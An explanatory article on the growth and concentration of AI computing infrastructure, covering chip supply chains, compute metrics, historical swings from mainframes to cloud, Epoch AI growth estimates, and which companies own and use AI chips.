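# The growth and centralisation of computing infrastructure, and their effect on technological progress

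## Computing infrastructure and its swings between central and dispersed

Computing infrastructure is the equipment that runs computer programs: chips, the servers that hold them, the data centres that house and cool the servers, and the networks and power lines that feed them. Since about 2023 its most visible growth has been in chips specialised for artificial intelligence, and a few companies own most of those chips. Whether such concentration helps or harms technological progress is an old question, because computing has moved back and forth between large shared machines and small private ones since the 1960s. In this field, "compute" means either computing capacity or the number of calculations done with it.

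### From chip design to developer

Making an AI chip involves several industries. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that most of these companies send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Both TSMC and the memory makers depend on specialised equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most complex piece, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its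 access to TSMC. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing part of the supply chain, which in late 2025 was probably memory.

Finished chips go into servers, and servers into data centres. The largest data centre operators, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use some of their capacity themselves, and all except Meta have a large business renting out the rest as cloud services, meaning computers that customers reach over a network and pay for by use. Newer companies such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. The final users are the frontier developers, which are the companies or divisions that train the most capable AI models, and many more firms, universities and individuals who use those models or train small ones.

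One layer can concentrate while another disperses. When Google and Amazon began designing chips, Nvidia gained competitors, but the same TSMC factories made the new chips, so fabrication was no less concentrated. In early 2026, five neoclouds were among the thirty largest cloud providers, according to figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group reported in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026). Customers have more sellers to choose from, but nearly all of these sellers draw on the same narrow supply of chips. The number of firms in a single layer is therefore a poor measure of how free developers are, since they depend on every layer at once.

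### FLOP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them running at that speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

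Epoch AI's *Estimation* guidelines for its database of notable models count low-precision and high-precision operations equally, although halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. FLOP counts also don't measure algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. A developer who reaches the same result with half the FLOP therefore looks smaller on this measure.

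Most large owners hold several types of chip, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database converts them all to H100-equivalents. It divides each type's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips of that type. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Peak speed comes from a specification sheet, though, and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how fast a chip can run a finished model. Leaving them out can make a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, the world's capacity for agentic inference, which is running models that work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates of the stock of chips also have limits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*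 database aims to count chips delivered, some of which may not be switched on for weeks or months, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

A data centre's capacity in megawatts is the most electrical power it can draw, but sources differ in which equipment they count. For example, 100,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each can draw 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres uses a factor from one Nvidia server design to add the rest of the servers and the networking equipment, which brings the total to about 174 megawatts of "IT power". Cooling and other overheads raise it to about 209 megawatts for a hyperscaler and about 244 for a typical other operator. One source may therefore list the same building at less than half the capacity given in another. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

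Megawatts also don't measure how much computing the chips do with the power. In Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database, the largest site by IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, at 946 megawatts, but 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 50% more compute per megawatt.

### Owners, sites and countries

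Centralisation is a rise in the share of computing capacity held by a few owners, sites or countries. These can change separately. When a company buys its rivals' data centres, ownership becomes more centralised even if the chips stay where they are. A company can also centralise its sites, by replacing ten small buildings with one large campus, without changing its market share.

AI compute is concentrated by owner and by country, but much less so by site. Hyperscalers own most of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that 13 large US data centres accounted for about 15% of all AI compute delivered by late 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Of the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

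Each figure depends on how data centres are counted or assigned to countries. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them; a stricter rule would produce more sites and less concentration. Compute can be assigned to a country by the owner's headquarters or by the location of the chips, so a US hyperscaler's data centre in Asia could count as American or Asian. Smuggling adds error to both methods. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there.

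The companies that own compute are also often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, own very little of the compute on which they train and run their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership figures credit all of that capacity to the cloud companies. Microsoft, in turn, rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. Google's total includes chips that serve its search and advertising business and its cloud customers, as well as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A ranking of owners is therefore a poor guide to who can train what. A ranking of users would be better, but it is harder to compile because the arrangement behind a given data centre is often secret.

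### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest firms. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the combined share of the largest three is 90%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

One firm with the whole market would give 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms would give 2,500. If the four shares were instead 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the largest three would still hold 90%, but the index would rise to 5,200 because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm. The combined share of the top three can be the same whether they are comparable rivals or include one dominant firm.

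A practical drawback of the index is that calculating it requires every firm's share. Computer Weekly reports Synergy's cloud shares for early 2026 as 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. The squares of these three shares sum to 1,421, which is only a minimum for the index because it leaves out the other firms.

Both measures also depend on what counts as the market. The same three companies took 63% of all cloud infrastructure revenue but 67% of public cloud revenue, which excludes services hosted privately for one customer. Neither figure includes Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, because it has no cloud division.

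### From mainframes to AI data centres

Early mainframes, the room-sized computers of the 1950s and 1960s, cost so much that most people could use one only by sharing it. At first, operators ran one job after another, and users came back later for the results. Time-sharing instead switched the processor rapidly between users. Because people type slowly and most tasks are small, a fast processor could work for one user while another was thinking, giving everyone the illusion of a private machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) unveiled its Compatible Time-Sharing System in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Virtues of Sharing*.

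*The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) reported that each of MIT's two installations of that system could serve about 30 people at a time and usually answered a small request within a few seconds. By its figures, the special equipment made an installation roughly 50% more expensive than an ordinary one. For a small business, the savings from sharing a computer far outweighed this extra expense. Time magazine reported in the mid-1960s that General Electric offered 25 shared hours a month on a large computer for $350, while renting a whole machine normally cost $13,000 a month.

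Prices like these led people to compare computing to electricity. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) imagined "information utilities" that would sell computation to homes and offices, and asked what kind of industry they would form. Nobody can store computation, so a supplier must own enough equipment for the busiest hour. Each rival supplier would also have to make a huge investment in software to run the service. These points favoured a regulated monopoly, like the telephone system of the day. Greenberger weighed them against the stimulus that competition gives to imagination and hard work, and predicted that without regulation one or two giant firms would probably dominate. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb of the period, also suggested that computing would become concentrated, because it held that bigger computers gave more computing per dollar.

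Computing dispersed over the next two decades because small machines became cheap. The Digital Equipment Corporation priced its PDP-8 minicomputer at $18,000, about six weeks' rent on General Electric's mainframe. The Computer History Museum's *DEC's Blockbuster* attributes the low price to small, inexpensive circuit modules and a machine that wired them together automatically. Integrated circuits came next, and by 1970 the newest model cost $6,500. At that price, a buyer could dedicate a computer to one task, such as monitoring patients in an operating room or running a baseball park's scoreboard. At one point, more than 100 companies made minicomputers, according to the museum's *Smaller is Better*.

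In *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008) show that time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s. Then the personal computer, built around a single-chip processor, made it obsolescent.

Some observers think computing alternates regularly between centralisation and decentralisation. In *More on smart vs. dumb, thick vs. thin*, Crawford quotes the abstract of a study of computer sales data that found two full cycles and predicted that a third would begin. Two cycles are weak evidence for a general law, and the causes differed from one swing to the next.

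The next shift came in 2006 with the public cloud. Networks had become fast enough to make distant machines convenient, and virtualisation software could divide one physical server into several that behaved like separate computers. Amazon launched its rented servers in the AWS post *Amazon EC2 Beta*, at 10 cents an hour each. Customers no longer had to buy enough hardware for their busiest day. One early user planned to analyse brain scans on 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks; at the launch price, 20 machines for two hours cost $4. Amazon promoted the service as levelling the playing field, a claim that later studies of start-ups have tested. The cloud centralised the ownership of computers while dispersing their use, so neither "central" nor "dispersed" fully described it.

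AI data centres have centralised computing further since 2023, even as computing became cheaper. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A comparable fall in cost dispersed computers in the 1960s because it lowered the price of the smallest machine worth having. For frontier AI, that price rose. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that have to work together, and developers who got more computing for their money built even bigger machines. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the basic unit of AI computing as having grown over a decade from a single chip to an entire data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $32 billion and have more than 250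 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Pace and direction

Concentration might change both the pace of progress, meaning how fast a technology improves or new results appear, and its direction, meaning which problems and methods receive effort. A field could advance quickly on work that suits giant clusters of chips while neglecting an approach that a small laboratory would have tried, and measuring pace alone would miss that neglect.

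Historical cases are suggestive but settle neither question. Fano credited MIT's shared machine with research in various fields that nobody would otherwise have undertaken. Users had also written more than half of the system's roughly 100 public commands, because people on one machine could easily pass programs to each other. This testimony comes from inside the project, though the count of commands is concrete. Minicomputers, which dispersed computing, have a similar record. The Computer History Museum's *The Price is Right* describes buyers who found no software for their novel tasks and wrote their own. New work flourished under both arrangements, but computers were also getting cheaper and better, and there is no version of the 1960s with only one arrangement to use for comparison.

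Modern research has more data but faces a similar difficulty. Market shares show who holds computing capacity, but they cannot show what would have happened if others had held it. Selection biases comparisons between laboratories with much compute and those with little, since strong researchers tend to go where the machines are. A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for only some people, removes much of this bias, but only for the people and period affected. Experimenters can vary the amount of compute directly at a scale they can afford, which is usually far below the frontier. Case reports can show how a particular owner used its position without establishing how typical that owner is.

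If the world's computing capacity more than doubles in a year, a university whose share of it halves still ends the year with more compute than it had. Whether its research suffers depends on whether good results require a fixed amount of compute or keeping up with the largest owners, which may vary by field.

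## Measurements of growth in computing capacity

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Most chip designers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, and cloud companies seldom publish how many they run, so analysts estimate growth from company accounts or from satellite images and building permits. Their estimates range from 17% a year for the electricity that data centres use to more than threefold for computing power. The rates differ mostly because the methods measure different things and start from different dates.

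### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia, which sells more AI compute than any other designer and discloses the most about it. Every quarter Nvidia reports its revenue from data centre products, including a separate figure for "compute", which excludes cables, switches and other networking equipment. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using Nvidia executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price to estimate how many chips were sold. The prices come from press reports and analysts, so Epoch AI uses ranges, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023.

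When computing capacity is estimated from chip revenue, an error in dividing the revenue among chip models can matter more than an error in price. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, brought in $4.6 billion in spring 2025. At about $11,400 each, that is roughly 400,000 chips. An H20 performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents. The same revenue from the B200, a flagship of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, would mean only about 124,000 chips at $37,000 each. But each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be about 314,000 H100-equivalents, about five times the H20 total.

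Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that, outside China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model counted 300,000 Hopper chips too many and about 460,000 Blackwell chips too few, and its total would be too low by a little under 900,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of all the compute sold by that time. The comparison is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had raised the Hopper prices it used for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures.

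There is less evidence on other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's AI revenue, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) bases its estimate of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips on about 1.3 million found at two large campuses and a guess that these were about half of the total. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon has disclosed. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* favours the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. This choice greatly affects the estimate of China's capacity but hardly affects the world total. With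 the higher figure, Huawei's chips for the year are equivalent to about 530,000 H100s, out of some 13 million H100-equivalents that all designers added.

All these figures count sales, so working capacity lags behind them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after it was delivered, though by late 2025 the company had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also book revenue before a cloud company receives anything, for example when it sells to a server maker. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the typical lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The lag makes the level of working capacity quite uncertain, but it affects the growth rate less, since a constant delay shifts the curve later without changing its slope.

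### Doubling every seven months or every nine

A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/T</sup> each year, because a year contains 12/*T* doublings. A doubling time of seven months gives a yearly factor of about 3.3, and nine months gives about 2.5. Over three years, the quantity grows by a factor of about 35 at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). In October 2026, it found that quarterly additions of computing power had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

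The starting date accounts for nearly all of the difference, because an estimate that starts in 2022 includes the surge of 2023 and one that starts in 2024 does not. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies quarterly sales by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5, or 37.5, which is an average of about 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 37.5). A longer series can lower the average again. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, a period that includes several years of slower growth before the surge.

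The year 2023 was unusual partly because Nvidia changed products. In Epoch AI's January table, Nvidia's sales rose from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 450,000 a year later. Demand after the release of ChatGPT raised the number of chips sold only 2.7-fold, from about 174,000 to 466,000. The rest of the increase came from the switch to the H100 from the A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, which counts as slightly less than a third of an H100. The estimate of growth since 2024 is therefore a better guide to the current pace.

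Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. But according to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all chip designers together sold in any quarter of 2024.

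The January and October estimates both describe additions, meaning the compute sold in each quarter. The total stock can grow at a different rate. It rose from about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 20 million a year later, so additions in 2025 were nearly twice all previous sales combined. Those additions were 2.7 times the additions of 2024, while the stock tripled. The stock grew faster than additions because so little compute had been sold before 2023.

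If additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate, and 60% of all compute would then always be less than a year old. If additions stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still rise from 20 million to 33 million in the first year and to 46 million in the second. A fall in chip sales growth therefore takes time to affect the capacity that developers can use.

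### The leading supercomputers since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) examines how large individual machines are and whether companies or governments own them, which cannot be determined from chip sales. It uses public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, drawn mainly from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers, and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. A system qualified if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. The paper measures growth across the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

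The performance of these leading systems, measured in 16-bit operations per second, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because the number of chips used and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power needs by a factor of 2.0. Performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because newer chips were more efficient. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed little, since data centres already lost only a small part of their electricity to them.

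In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had about 28,000 chips, its hardware cost about $200 million, and it needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Colossus had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts.

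The measured growth rate also depends on the starting date. Colossus was just over 50 times as fast as Summit, an increase of only about 1.9 times a year. Summit and several other systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the trend line for their time. Pilz and colleagues left these years out of the regression because they had too little data. A trend fitted from 2017 would probably be flatter.

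Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public machines, and companies also built many more machines. By 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. Public researchers can also rent company machines through the cloud, so the ownership figures understate the computing capacity available to them.

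The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so the study does not compare individual companies. The shift from public to private ownership is large enough to hold even if many systems are missing. It may be even larger than measured, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. However, the 1% threshold could exaggerate the shift, because as the leading machines grow, it excludes more of the modest new clusters that a university might buy. The cost figures are also rough, and 90% of them are expected to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

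### Records for a single site

Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. In September 2026, it estimated that the 86 sites it covered accounted for 44% of the world's AI compute. Images and permits give good evidence of when a building is ready and how much power it can draw. To estimate computing power, Epoch AI also has to establish or assume which chips are inside.

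The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record that month with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus overtook it in September and reached 200,000 the following February. Amazon's New Carlisle campus reached 300,000 in June 2025 and 470,000 in December. After that, the lead alternated between New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus, which had about 760,000 by late May 2026. At the end of 2025, the largest site had only a little over 2% of all the AI compute ever sold.

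The record for electrical power has grown more slowly than the record for computing power. Epoch AI found that the power record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year, while the computing record had grown 3.3 times a year. These rates imply that computing power per watt at the record sites rose about 1.4 times a year. This is close to the 1.34 times a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for an earlier period, so more efficient chips explain the gap well.

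Chips differ in how much power they need for the same compute, which adds some noise. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at about 740 watts per H100-equivalent, and Nvidia's B200 at about 475. This helps explain why New Carlisle, which Amazon built around the Trainium2, leads on power but not on compute. Both trends are also based on about two years of data and a handful of record-setting expansions, so a single delayed building could shift them noticeably.

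### Chips, dollars and watts

Different measures give different growth figures even for the same chips. The sums below come from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table and cover the same quarter in two successive years. They exclude Amazon's oldest chips because the table gives no price or power rating for them.

| AI chips sold | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
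| Number of chips | 2.0 million | 2.7 million | 1.3 times |
| Purchase cost | $29 billion | $51 billion | 1.8 times |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.1 gigawatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 2.0 times |
| H100-equivalents | 1.3 million | 3.9 million | 3.0 times |

Chip purchases rose by only a third, but the average chip was much more powerful. Its price and electricity use also rose, though more slowly than its computing power. At the prices in the table, one H100-equivalent costs about $38,000 in A100s, $25,000 in H100s and $17,000 in B300s, an improved Blackwell chip. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are much cheaper still per H100-equivalent, because the table records what the two companies pay their suppliers, not a market price. The growth in compute per dollar therefore reflects both better chips and a changing mix of buyers.

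Company capital expenditure has grown at nearly the same rate as spending on chips. The International Energy Agency reported in its 2026 update on energy and AI that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected the total to rise by another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The five already invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. These totals overstate spending on AI because they include land, buildings, power equipment and computers for other purposes, but they also leave out neoclouds and other data centre builders. US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, which Epoch AI says is double its share before the AI boom.

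Epoch AI uses the growth in spending as a rough check on the growth in compute. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing capacity added each year grew about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3), somewhat less than the 2.7-fold growth in the sales data for 2025. The arrival of Blackwell probably explains part of the difference, since a new generation of chips brings several years' improvement in computing per dollar at once.

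### Electricity use

Electricity use has grown more slowly than any of these. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 by the IEA's figures, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. That was 17% more than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose about 50%.

The total grew slowly because most data centres mainly run things other than AI, such as websites, payment systems and company databases. If AI-focused centres grew 50%, the whole sector grew 17%, and other centres did not shrink, then AI-focused centres used at most about a third of the sector's electricity in 2024. The figure for all data centres is therefore a poor measure of the growth of AI compute, although it is useful for planning national grids.

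The 50% figure is harder to reconcile with the growth in chips. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold through 2025 by 2.5, to allow for servers, networking and cooling, and got about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The same calculation for chips sold through 2024 gives about 14 gigawatts, so the power needed to run every chip at full load more than doubled in a year. The IEA's own satellite tracking is consistent with this faster rate. The capacity of "AI factories", the IEA's term for the most advanced AI data centres, more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to growing at least 2.1 times a year.

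Most estimates have AI power *capacity* slightly more than doubling each year, while estimated *consumption* grew by half. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, and the IEA notes that operators fill new data centres with servers gradually and often secure a larger grid connection than they need at first. A burst of construction therefore raises capacity well before it raises consumption. The IEA's category of AI-focused centres may also include older buildings whose consumption grows little, and leave out AI chips in general-purpose centres. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

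Electricity use is also a poor measure of how much work the chips do. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software and hardware. Meanwhile, users have moved to tasks such as video generation and long-running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

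## Measurements of who owns, sells and uses the capacity

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total stock multiplied over the same period. Cloud revenue, however, has recently become less centralised.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows why ownership and use need separate figures. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's.

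### Owners of AI chips

Google owns the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four companies hold mostly Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

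The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Google's TPU capacity grew from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 3.7 million a year later, or from roughly 13% of the world's AI compute to 19%. That growth probably explains much of the rise in the five companies' combined share.

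Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally, aiming to show which companies control the chips, so it ignores some joint ventures with outside investors and loans secured on the hardware. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes the 71% slightly too low, though these chips are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

### How Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales

Nvidia rarely reveals how much any one company buys, and many customers buy through server makers. But it does tell investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from "large cloud service providers" as a group. That share was about half in most of the quarters for which it gave a figure in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the total to between 55% and 60%.

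Epoch AI splits that total using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI takes rounded averages and divides them by 0.88, because data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year. Meta's 9.5% of total revenue, for example, becomes about 11% of data centre revenue.

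Epoch AI had no such analysts' estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares itself:

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

The increase in Meta's share is inferred from its capital spending. If its share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of that spending in 2025 than in 2024, which is implausible for a company that was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Meta's announced plan to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, about 12.5% of all those sold, gives some support for a higher share, but Meta never confirmed that it had bought them.

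Oracle's share is less certain, because Omdia's count for 2024 is the only analyst estimate. Oracle's capital expenditure in 2025 was about half of Meta's, but Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of it went on chips because Oracle leases its buildings. The split between Amazon and Google is also partly a guess. Nvidia's disclosures implied that the cloud companies' combined share had risen, but Epoch AI lacked the evidence to separate Amazon from Google, so it gave them equal shares of Nvidia's sales.

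In the last step, Epoch AI raises hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6% to account for discounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price. A hyperscaler then gets about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

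The five companies' combined share is more reliable than the ranking among them. If Epoch AI has credited Amazon with chips that Google bought, the error affects the ranking but not the total, and Nvidia's disclosures limit how wrong the total can be. AMD discloses less about its customers. Epoch AI extends a single estimate for 2024 and assumes that Meta bought about half the units of most AMD models in 2025, with a range of 30% to 60%.

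The evidence is better for some smaller owners. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimates from the power needs of newer chips that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. At typical rental prices, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. Dozens of smaller neoclouds, as well as companies with government-backed projects outside the United States and other firms, together own roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips, but no comprehensive breakdown exists.

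Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership trend because the data were not final. Hyperscalers' share may have grown more slowly since then, or fallen. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers made up a little over 50% of data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that other customers had led its growth. Google is no longer the only owner of TPUs. Anthropic ordered enough for about a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the TPUs expected that year.

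### The developers who use the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and running their models, regardless of who owned it. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
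| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the uncertainty. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that each year's additions had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

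The main evidence on Anthropic's capacity is a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or much of its capacity arrived late in the year. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

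For Google DeepMind, the hard part is separating the laboratory from its parent. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, estimates that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind:

5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million

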